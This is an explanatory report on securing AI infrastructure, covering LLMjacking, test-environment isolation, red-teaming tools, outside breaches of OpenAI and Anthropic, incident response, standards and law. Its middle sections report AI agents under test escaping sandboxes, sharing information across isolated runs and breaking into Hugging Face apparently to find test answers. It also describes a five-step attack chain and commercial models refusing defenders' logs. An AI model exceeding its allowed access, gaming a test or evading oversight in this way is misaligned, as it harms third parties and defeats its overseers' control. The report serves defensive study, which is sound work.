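In 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a flaw in how NVIDIA's container toolkit starts containers. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that a malicious container could use the flaw to gain full control of the machine, including everything other customers were running on it. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of its GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on clusters, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025).

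A private network doesn't help much against a flaw that lets code escape from a container, because the attacker may be a paying customer who is allowed to start containers. A provider that rents GPUs to strangers has to install the fix for such a flaw immediately, and should put each customer in a separate virtual machine so that escaping from a container isn't enough to reach other customers. A company that runs only its own containers is in less danger, though a tampered image could still exploit the flaw.

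Attackers kept finding flaws in this layer of software in 2026. In one intrusion, they used a vulnerability in a LiteLLM gateway to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. Limiting what each user's key can do is sensible, but a flaw like this one removes the benefit, so the gateway also needs network-level protection.

### Closing the cluster, and what it costs in speed

Nothing on a cluster should be reachable from the internet unless somebody has approved it. Usually only the customers' entry point and a login service for staff need public addresses. Logging in takes a researcher about a minute a day. Blocking outgoing connections is more disruptive, because a script that downloads a new dataset fails until somebody approves the address. If approval takes a day, a researcher who needs new addresses for two experiments a month will start both a day late. A list of addresses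 approved in advance avoids most of that wait.

Services inside the network should also prove their identity to each other, typically with certificates. An intruder who takes over a notebook then can't send commands to the inference server just because both are on the same network. This mainly adds work for the engineers who run the system, but it also slows researchers, who can no longer write a small tool and connect it to everything the same afternoon. An expired certificate can also stop a job.

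Separating customers and projects leaves hardware idle. Two teams that each need a machine 40% of the time could mostly share one, but if each team has its own, both machines are idle 60% of the time. A company can reserve machines for outside customers and confidential data, and let its other projects share machines under different accounts. For example, a team that handles a bank's letters shouldn't share storage with a team that tries out models from unknown sources.

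Patching interrupts long training runs only briefly, although researchers may resist it because of the interruption. If a run saves its progress every hour and takes 20 minutes to restart, a planned monthly update can wait for the next save and lose only the restart time, which is less than 0.05% of the month. An emergency update at a random moment also loses half an hour of work on average. A new driver that breaks the training code can cause a much longer delay, so the team should first test new drivers on one or two machines.

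Each job should get a credential that opens only the data it needs and expires soon after the job ends. A three-week training run outlasts an eight-hour credential, so the cluster has to renew the credential automatically. If renewal fails at midnight and nobody notices until eight, the GPUs sit idle for eight hours. At the cloud prices that Lumelsky and Elbaz give for NVIDIA's A100, $3 to $4 an hour, this wastes $1,500 to $2,000 on 64 GPUs, but adding an alarm for failed renewals is cheaper than going back to permanent keys.

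Spending caps are the easiest of these controls to set up. They delay researchers only when a legitimate experiment reaches the limit and has to wait for someone to raise it.

### Stolen access to models

The caps matter more now that LLMjacking, the trade in stolen model access that Fireworks linked to its breaches, has grown. Google's security teams described the trade in the report *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on 2 November 2026 according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. Google found daily charges of more than $100,000, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thieves.

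Criminals who hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency run up costs more slowly. Eight stolen A100s cost their owner about $580 to $770 a day at the prices above. A stolen key to a model provider gives access to far more computing power than the victim rented, and the thief can resell that access. One service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*.

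In the most extreme case, a criminal who supplied this service made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs, according to Help Net Security. If those calls produced the whole bill, each cost about $2, which would take very long prompts or answers. Infor.pl gives the eight hours and the million dollars as separate facts, so the bill may have built up over a longer period.

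Thieves can sometimes get a key without breaking in. Google long treated some of its keys only as identifiers for billing, and developers put them in public web pages. When someone turned on Google's Gemini models in a project, that project's existing keys began to work for those models too. Researchers found 2,863 such keys on the public internet, according to The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026). Google says it now detects leaked keys and blocks them from Gemini.

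The same article mentions a user's unconfirmed claim that a stolen key cost him $82,314 in two days, when he usually spent $180 a month. A cap of $50 a day would have allowed him eight times his usual spending and limited the loss to $100.

A hypothetical example shows how a spending cap and an alert work together. The company with the bank's letters spends $200 on a model provider on a normal weekday and almost nothing at weekends. A thief starts using the company's key at 18:00 on a Friday, spending $5,000 an hour, and staff don't return until 09:00 on Monday. The company could set an alert at $500 a day, a cap at $1,000 a day, or both.

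| Protection | Thief's spending | Effect on the company's own use |
|---|---|---|
| None | $315,000 | None until Monday |
| Alert that nobody reads until Monday | $315,000 | None until Monday |
| Alert, with somebody cancelling the key an hour later | $5,300 | A short break while staff replace the key |
| Cap | $3,800 | Blocked for almost the whole weekend and on Monday morning |
| Cap, and an alert answered in an hour | $800 | Blocked for about 54 minutes |

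The cap saves about $311,000 by itself. Without an alert, the thief uses up each day's allowance within 12 minutes of midnight, and the bank gets no drafted replies on Monday until somebody works out why. Adding the alert saves only another $3,000 but gets the service running again on Friday evening. The alert has to reach someone on duty who is allowed to cancel the key. Waiting for the invoice is much worse. Providers bill in cycles, so a victim may not notice the theft until the thief has used a massive number of tokens, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

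Both controls also depend on up-to-date spending figures. If the provider reports them six hours late, the thief can spend another $30,000 before the cap takes effect.

A cap should cover the whole billing account, because a cap on each key is too weak. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google's description of a thief who kept creating and deleting accounts to get around such limits while watching the victim's bill. The stolen credential also must not be able to raise the cap. @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* summarises an earlier Google report, from September 2026, in which an intruder used the victim's cloud account to request a larger GPU allowance.

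In several incidents, the victim's AI services were off until the intruders switched them on. A company should therefore set an alert for any use of a provider's models, even if it doesn't use them itself. It should also investigate any stolen key as a possible data theft, since some keys give access to uploaded files as well as models.

### Test environments are infrastructure too

Engineers often build test environments quickly, for temporary use, and leave them out of the inventory and the patching schedule. But developers run their least predictable software in these environments. When testing how well a model can attack computer systems, they may also switch off the safeguards that are in the versions customers use.

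OpenAI was running tests of this kind in July 2026. The test machines had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a package service on OpenAI's research network, and that service could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, AI agents under test exploited previously unknown flaws in the service and had internet access from 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, apparently looking for answers to their test. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

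The separation between test runs also failed. Many jobs used the same credential for the package service, and agents that should have worked alone exchanged information through that service. The usual protections against model misbehaviour, which might have stopped the agents, were absent. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had not extended its production safeguards to all internal tests, and its monitors of models' reasoning did not run on these tests.

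The package service was a private mirror, which companies use to protect themselves from malicious packages. It also became a route to the internet, because every test machine could reach it and it had the internet access they lacked. A company can reduce this risk by having one machine download and check packages, then copying them to a separate mirror with no internet access. New packages take longer to arrive, but taking over the mirror from a test machine no longer provides a route to the internet.

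OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, a team saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of the package service. They took it offline, removed the shared credential from new jobs and blocked the flaw they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents found another flaw within days, because the repair had left the service in place as a possible route to the internet.

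Afterwards, OpenAI changed the design so that security should not depend on any single control. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, with firewalls that the test jobs can't reconfigure. High-risk jobs may not reach the internet, even indirectly, but they may use a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web pages. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing the shared services, using its own models to look for weaknesses, and monitoring the reasoning of its most capable models during tests.

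OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they should do well on that incident and may do worse on a new one.

The changes slowed OpenAI's research considerably. It paused some training, moved staff to security work and reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest planned training run of one kind was still on hold when it published its account on 26 August. Some of this disruption came from rebuilding in a hurry, and a developer that designs the isolation before testing should face less of it.

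Anthropic's failure was simpler. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems from an outside company's test environment. Somebody had left the internet connection open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out of the environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. A letter to Anthropic published by the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, says the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months.

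Anthropic says that its internal security did not contribute to these incidents, which is true in the sense that they happened on somebody else's machines. But the company had begun a large effort to harden its own systems in April, and it acknowledges that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had blocked outgoing traffic from its clusters by default, made services verify each other's identity and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to weights or customer data. The outside test environment did not get these protections, although the same models ran there with fewer safeguards.

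Anthropic has since moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes and added a monitor that blocks a suspected escape before the action runs, then alerts a person. It asks outside testers to follow these rules:

- Run tests without internet access by default, apart from a connection to the model, and keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox.
- Check that the sandbox is closed before every evaluation.
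- Make sure that each task can be solved, because models look for other routes when it can't.
- Tell the model what it must not do, for example that it should not access the internet. Don't tell it that it has no access, since this may be false and may lead it to treat real systems as simulated.
- Watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test, and stop the run if it goes outside the agreed limits.

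Checking the sandbox before each run is worthwhile because developers run these tests thousands of times. If one run in 1,000 starts with an open connection and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one open run in 2,000 is 86%. An automatic check that catches 95% of the errors reduces this to about 10%. But a single mistake in a shared template could open all 2,000 runs, in which case one check at the start could prevent the whole problem. Such a check would not have prevented OpenAI's incident, because the sandbox had no direct connection to find. Preventing that incident required independent layers and fewer shared services.

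Attackers can also use a neglected test environment to attack someone else. OpenAI's agents used a sandbox that a customer of the cloud platform Modal had left open to anyone on the internet. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer as saying that the platform itself "wasn't compromised". The customer could have kept the agents out of its sandbox by requiring a login.

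The company with the bank's letters doesn't test models for their hacking skills, so it can manage with less. Its test environment needs an owner, a place in the inventory and the patching schedule, its own low spending cap and a shutdown date. Most tests can use invented letters and a key that gives access to nothing else. Invented letters won't include some of the odd things real customers write, so the last test before release should use real ones, on a machine with no outgoing connection.

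## Testing the system and responding to intrusions

After a company restricts access to its cluster and cleans up its test environment, it still needs someone to try to get past the controls to find out whether they work. It also needs a plan for responding to a successful intrusion.

### Three kinds of test

In a penetration test, specialists attack the company's machines and accounts with its permission. They might start with only the public address of the letter service, or with an ordinary employee's login, and try to reach the stored letters. They describe each successful route in enough detail for the engineers to repeat the attack after the repair. The testers attack only what the contract covers, and internal tools are easy to leave out of it. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that the company had not regularly reviewed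 the security of tools such as its sandboxes, which employees often modified. OpenAI says it now reviews them regularly.

In automated probing, a program sends a model hundreds or thousands of hostile messages and scores the answers. PyPI's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes a free tool that looks for data leakage, prompt injection, jailbreaks (messages that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and many other weaknesses. Some of its probes are fixed, and others adapt during the test. Microsoft's PyRIT is a framework for scripting attacks that take several messages, which matters because a model that refuses a direct request may comply later in the conversation.

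Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo* explains that teams using promptfoo write prompts, expected outputs and scoring rules in configuration files. The tool can run the same tests whenever somebody changes the model or its instructions. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying the company behind promptfoo, so anyone using the tool to compare OpenAI's models with a rival's now relies on one of the companies being compared. However, the code is open, so a sceptical user can read the tests.

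Robustness libraries are for classifiers, models that put an input into one of several categories. The best-known library is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). If the company with the bank's letters sorted them as scanned images, ART could calculate which tiny changes to the pixels would increase the model's error most, make those changes and measure how many letters the model still sorted correctly. A good score applies only to the attacks and the size of change the engineer chose. Some defences only make this calculation fail, so an attacker with a different method can still get through.

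The release dates in the table come from *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (Agent Security Index, 2026), which took them from GitHub on 9 November.

| Test | Input | Output | What it misses | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Permission, a list of targets and a time limit | Routes that worked, with evidence | Excluded systems and later changes | A service, so the company has to repeat it |
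| garak | A model or chat system | Success rate for each kind of attack | Attacks that its probes don't cover | NVIDIA and volunteers; version 0.17.1, 16 October 2026 |
| PyRIT | A target and a scripted attack | Conversations and their scores | Attacks that nobody thought to script | Microsoft; version 1.1.0, 4 September 2026 |
| promptfoo | Prompts, expected outputs and scoring rules | Passes and failures, comparable between versions | Failures that the rules don't describe | OpenAI; version 0.125.1, 25 October 2026 |
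| ART | A trained classifier and labelled examples | Altered examples and accuracy on them | Stolen keys, unpatched servers and larger changes | Started by IBM, hosted by the Linux Foundation; check that it supports the classifier's framework |

None of these tools replaces a scanner for model files. Kellas and colleagues, and more recently Qin and colleagues, measured how often such scanners are wrong, but there is less evidence for choosing a tool that probes behaviour. Agent Security Index compares 16 such tools by features, licence and release date, but has not tested any in a laboratory.

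### How to read a clean result

Suppose a team sends its letter assistant 300 hostile messages and none succeeds. If each message independently had a probability p of success, the probability of 300 failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The test therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the success rate. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound.

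At a million hostile requests a day, a 1% success rate would mean 10,000 successes. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 attempts are too few to show that. The free edition of promptfoo allows 10,000 probes a month. If all of them failed, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.03%, or 300 successes a day. The team would need about three million attempts without a success to lower the bound to one success a day.

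These bounds are too low if the attempts resemble each other. If the 300 messages are ten ideas, each reworded 30 times, and the rewording makes no difference, the team has made only ten attempts, and ten failures in a row give an upper bound of 26%.

The program that scores the answers also makes mistakes. If it misses 30% of successful attacks, the upper bound on the attack success rate after 300 attempts with no recorded success rises from 1% to 1.4%. If it wrongly reports success for 2% of harmless answers, the team should expect about six false alarms in 300 attempts, and someone has to read them.

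According to AppSec Santa, version 0.14.1 of garak added bootstrapped confidence intervals, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results. These are useful when some attacks succeed. When none does, every new sample also contains no successes, so a simple bootstrap gives a range from zero to zero. The calculation above is a better choice in that case.

These calculations apply only to messages like the ones in the test, and attackers can send different ones. They can read a refusal, change the message and try again. A developer who fixes every failure in a fixed test set will eventually pass it, perhaps because a filter now recognises those particular phrases. The set is still worth running after each update, to check that old weaknesses haven't come back. To find new ones, the company needs people or adaptive programs that haven't been told what the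 defences are designed to catch. It should also add the attacks it finds in its own logs to the test set.

### What outsiders found at OpenAI

Some of the most informative tests of 2026 were by outsiders who chose their own route. rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, describe how they reached OpenAI's internal code in July. These are the online names of three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security start-up. Their attack had five steps:

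1. OpenAI's public forum ran on Discourse, another company's software. Discourse passed certain uploaded images to a small library called libheif.
2. The library's developers had changed some faulty code the year before, but the version installed with Discourse didn't include the change. A specially made image could therefore run code on the forum's server.
3. The researchers used this flaw to gain administrative control of the forum.
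4. OpenAI's employees could sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. A mistake in the sign-in system let the researchers take over several employees' accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.
5. Codex was connected to GitHub. As proof, the researchers used an employee's account to propose a harmless change in OpenAI's main internal repository.

All this took less than 72 hours. The researchers used Claude, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 detected that the fix was missing but could not produce a working attack. Anthropic then released Opus 5, which produced one in about three hours, according to Mediafax's *Război între AI-uri*. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* notes that the researchers had a version with looser restrictions for authorised security work. An ordinary customer might therefore not have got the same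 help.

OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report. It says the repository doesn't contain model weights or all of its code, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. The researchers say they avoided learning anything sensitive, so nobody outside OpenAI has checked how much a thief could have taken.

OpenAI paid them $6,500 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. It said the programme explicitly excluded tests of the forum, and that it was paying only for the flaw on its own side. The exclusion was reasonable because the forum ran on Discourse's servers, but a criminal would have ignored it. A company can test for such attacks by agreeing on a joint test with its supplier, or by assuming that the supplier's server is already compromised and testing what an intruder could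 reach from there. The second test could have found the sign-in mistake even if nobody knew about the image library.

OpenAI raised its bug bounty rewards in November. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) lists base rewards of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. The company will top up awards made in the 30 days before the announcement, but Hacktron's award of 1 September came too early to qualify. According to Zhang in *Partnering with OpenAI*, the company did engage Hacktron to look for more flaws, starting with connections to outside services.

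### What outsiders found at Anthropic

Cathedral Systems, a start-up founded by former US government staff, made a similar claim about Anthropic in October. Its researchers spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. They then used AI agents to attack the business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and the agents got in within 12 hours. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages among the data the agents reached.

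Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed data in a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, including contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It also took the affected services offline until their suppliers confirmed the repairs, according to Инк, which summarised a Washington Post report.

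Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the bounty programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both companies have a commercial interest in their version, because Cathedral sells security services and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought they exposed a gap in how Anthropic deals with software suppliers.

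Stamos's view fits the undisputed facts. Nobody claims that Cathedral reached the weights, but it reached Slack channels where staff discussed Anthropic's most advanced models, and research know-how can leak through such messages. In both this attack and Hacktron's, the weak point was ordinary software from a supplier, which probing a model's behaviour would not have found.

### Responding to an intrusion

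Most of the response depends on preparations that the company makes before anyone breaks in. The company with the bank's letters could use this procedure:

1. Keep logs where an intruder can't delete them. Each machine sends a copy of its records to a separate account as it writes them. The machine has permission to add records but not to change or remove them.
2. Isolate the affected machines. Disconnect them from the network, but copy their disks and memory before switching them off, because some evidence exists only while they are running.
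3. Revoke every credential the intruder could have reached. Give new ones only to machines known to be clean.
4. Rebuild the machines from files whose hashes or signatures someone has verified. Repairing a compromised machine in place risks leaving something behind.
5. Decide whether each model and dataset the intruder could reach is still trustworthy.
6. Notify the people affected, and tell them what to do.

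Logs have to be kept long enough to show how an intrusion began. The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July went unnoticed for about three months, so a company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have lost those from the start of a similar one. The logs also have to be stored where administrators' ordinary accounts can't delete them. In the October attack on LiteLLM, someone used a stolen account to delete the workflow records.

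Hugging Face took most of these steps after OpenAI's agents broke in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws that let the intruder in, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. The intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day. A small firm can do this too, but only if it pays a person or an outside service to be on call.

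### Deciding what to trust and whom to tell

After an attack on an ordinary program, engineers can usually rebuild it from reviewed source code in minutes or hours, then compare the suspect version with the clean one and read the differences. When they compare two versions of a model's weights, they can see that the numbers differ but can seldom tell what the changes do. Retraining the model doesn't give them a clean copy to check the suspect weights against, because two runs on the same data rarely produce identical weights.

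The company therefore has to base its decision mainly on what the intruder could have done, and when.

| What the records show | What to do with the model or dataset |
|---|---|
| The intruder could read it but not change it | Keep using it, but assume that someone has a copy |
| The intruder could change it, and a hash from before the intrusion is stored elsewhere | Keep it if the hash matches; otherwise restore the old version |
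| The intruder could change the training data or code before or during training | Restore the data and code, go back to weights saved before the intruder arrived, and train again |
| The records are missing or incomplete | Assume the worst case that they don't rule out |

Retraining may cost the company with the bank's letters a few hundred dollars, so it needn't spend long on the question. A frontier developer has more to lose. Suppose a 90-day training run costs $78 million, the reported cost of GPT-4, and the developer discovers on the last day that an intruder has been able to change the training data since day 70. Repeating the last 20 days costs about $17 million. If the developer can't rule out from its logs that the intruder arrived on day 40, it has to repeat 50 days for about $43 million, which is $26 million more than it would have spent with good logs.

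Clean test results on a suspect model are weak evidence against a backdoor whose trigger only the intruder knows. Whether a developer keeps a model that passes could reasonably depend on what the model does. A wrong answer does much less harm if it comes from a model that suggests topics for letters, which employees then check, than if it comes from an agent that runs commands.

Hugging Face had verified that its container images and published packages were clean, but said only that it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and hosted applications. The weaker wording may be partly due to the enormous number of files that users upload, but it is also a more honest way to describe a model that nobody can fully inspect.

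Deciding whom to notify is harder for similar reasons. The publisher of a program can tell users to remove version 1.107.0 and install a clean release. A model's users may have fine-tuned it, compressed it or trained another model on its answers, and the publisher often has no list of the resulting models. Users may also not realise that a model with a different name came from the compromised one.

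If somebody steals a model's weights, the company can't cancel the copy as it could a stolen key. Weights can also reveal parts of their training data, so if the letter-sorting model is stolen, the company may have to warn the bank's customers even though the letters themselves were stored elsewhere. The company should test in advance how much the model has memorised, for example by checking whether it will complete a real letter when given the beginning.

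An early notice is often incomplete. Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their access tokens while it was still working out whether the intruder had reached any customer data. Fireworks first told customers that it had no evidence of access to models or datasets, and had to correct this in November. A company can reduce the damage from such a correction by listing what it hasn't yet checked, so that customers can take their own precautions.

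### When the model refuses to help

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions to examine. One person spending a minute on each would need about seven working weeks. The company used AI agents to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. It says the agents did in hours what would usually take days.

Hugging Face first sent the logs to leading commercial models, but the logs contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face doesn't name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside Hugging Face.

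CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports the argument that followed. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and research fellow at King's College London, said that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models. But providers can't easily tell defenders from attackers. In other recent attacks, intruders persuaded models to help by pretending to do defensive work. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, wanted providers to keep the safeguards but give approved users more access.

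AI companies had already begun giving defenders special access to their models. OpenAI announced its Daybreak programme in May, with less restricted models for verified defenders, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies access to its unreleased Mythos Preview model. After the July incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme (OpenAI, 2026).

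In August, OpenAI split access for Daybreak's partners into two tiers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. The Blue tier provides general models for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking repairs. The Red tier adds models trained to find and test vulnerabilities, including one that refuses fewer high-risk requests. In November, the company announced $1 billion in subsidised AI access over six months for organisations that protect critical digital infrastructure, as India TV News reports in *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws*.

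These programmes help organisations that apply before they need them. A firm that applies only after discovering an intruder may not be approved in time, and a 30-person company may not qualify. Even approved users may have to send the provider their logs, including any passwords in them.

Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to check it before an incident. A smaller firm may not own suitable hardware, but it could arrange help in advance from a security company that does. It should test whichever arrangement it chooses on logs from an old attack or a penetration test, with the real credentials removed. If the model refuses or misses most of the attack, the firm still has time to choose another.

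## Having the work checked from outside

A developer can learn about its own security from tests and logs, but customers, insurers and regulators see only what the developer shows them. A bank that is about to give the developer its letters has to judge from that evidence whether the security is real.

### Four grades of evidence

A published policy is the weakest evidence of a company's security. Anthropic's announcement that two people must authorize access to its weights is a commitment that others can hold the company to later, but it doesn't show that the control works. A specific policy is still better evidence than a general one, because an employee or an intruder could prove it false.

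In a self-assessment, a developer checks its own security controls against a list. Poireault (2026), in *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus*, describes RAID-AI, a framework that helps organisations assess how prepared they are for ransomware attacks on AI systems. A completed assessment suggests that staff have looked for gaps. The gaps they report are more believable than the strengths, because a company has little reason to invent weaknesses.

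An auditor's report is based on an outsider's inspection of settings and records, often as they stood on a single date. In SOC 2, a common kind of audit for cloud companies, a Type 1 report covers the design of controls on one day, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period of months. An auditor who visited LiteLLM in September 2026 could truthfully have reported its one-laptop rule for releases, but the project relaxed that rule just before the October attack.

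The strongest evidence comes from people who try to break in. A successful attempt proves that the route they used was open, but a failed one shows only that those people, with that access and that much time, did not get in. If Cathedral had reported only its failed attack on Anthropic's own software, Anthropic would have looked secure, although Cathedral's researchers soon got in through suppliers' software.

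A reader who sees a system described as "red-teamed" still has to ask who the testers were, what access they started with, how long they had and which systems they had to leave alone. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second among the most cost-effective tasks in AI security. Some of the authors have a commercial interest in such tests, so RAND had reviewers with no such interest check the recommendations for bias.

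### What the guides make a developer do and show

All the main guides are voluntary, and they differ mostly in how much an outsider could check. SP 800-218A, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds tasks for AI models to the agency's general guide to secure software development. These include protecting weights and training data from unauthorized access and changes, and looking for signs of poisoning before training. The guide comes with no certificate, so a developer has to assemble its own evidence for each task. NIST (2025) has proposed mapping these tasks to SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, if it gets the resources. Companies that already use the catalogue could then build on their existing work.

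*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, covers an organisation's security more broadly. It applies NIST's existing cybersecurity framework to AI, and its three parts are securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. A sample entry in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) recommends giving AI systems their own traceable identities and credentials, so that staff can tell which system did what. An organisation usually assesses itself against such outcomes.

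A developer that claims to follow the profile should state which version it follows. Comments on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026. In May, a NIST manager expected the profile to appear "sometime this summer", according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). However, NIST's plan that month still included another public draft before the final version.

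NIST's control overlays should be more useful to an auditor. Each one selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53 for one kind of AI system, and NIST already publishes procedures for assessing those controls. The series will cover predictive AI, generative AI, AI agents and the development of secure AI systems. NIST (2026) released an outline of the method and the predictive AI volume in January. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* (NIST, 2025), updated on 8 January 2026, lists no published overlay, and NIST was still drafting both in May.

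NIST has also drafted SP 800-239, on AI data centres. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the draft divides responsibility among the building's operator, its tenants and the owners of the models, with most emphasis on the operator. A company that rents machines could use this division to ask its provider which controls the provider covers. Mondaq also notes that voluntary NIST guides tend to become requirements. US government contractors, for example, already have to implement SP 800-53.

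*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, covers AI agents that get out of control during training or testing. It calls them "super intelligence" agents because a recent executive order requires agencies to use that term for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The ten practices include drills, independent external auditors and a rule that work resumes only when the developer's leaders are satisfied with the precautions, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies count something as an incident only if nobody instructed the agent to do what it did, which excludes cases where an agent follows an attacker's prompt injection. A developer could therefore truthfully report no such incidents in a year when attackers hijacked its agents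 several times.

The European standards body ETSI has published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems, from design to disposal, under 13 principles. The standard requires developers to test a model's security before release ("shall") but only recommends that they use independent testers ("should"), so a developer can meet the mandatory requirements without any outside testing.

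The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is stricter about defining the security target. Its security commitments apply to models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable general-purpose models. A company that signs must state which attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outsiders without state backing, which makes the target close to that of RAND's SL3. The company must choose measures to match, such as keeping a register of every device that stores weights and reviewing access at least every six months, but it can substitute others that achieve the same objectives. It reports the details to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

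| Guide | Evidence it mainly produces | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A | The developer's own records for each task | Voluntary; final since July 2024 |
| Cyber AI Profile | Self-assessment against a list of outcomes | Voluntary; still a preliminary draft in May 2026 |
| Control overlays | Controls that an auditor can test one by one | Voluntary; planned for 2026 to early 2027 |
| SP 800-239 | A division of duties between provider and customer | Voluntary; draft, with comments closed on 25 September 2026 |
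| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Drill results, incident records and outside audits | Voluntary; published 16 October 2026 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Test records and documents for 13 principles | Voluntary; published European standard |
| EU Code of Practice | A stated security goal and reports to the AI Office | Voluntary to sign; published July 2025 |

### What the law requires

Laws add penalties, but most of them leave the choice of security measures to the developer.

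| Law | Security duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents | Binding since August 2025; the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents, within 24 hours, with more detail within 72 hours | Reporting binding since 11 September 2026; most other duties start on 11 December 2027 |
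| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights, and do what they published | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | Passed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits | Audit duty starts in 2028 |

The AI Act does not define "adequate". Developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply, which gives them a reason to sign it even though it is voluntary. The Commission can also demand information, and it sent requests about security practices in August 2026. Such a request doesn't mean that a developer has broken the law. The Commission can fine companies for incorrect or misleading answers, so what they tell it deserves more trust than what they write in a blog post.

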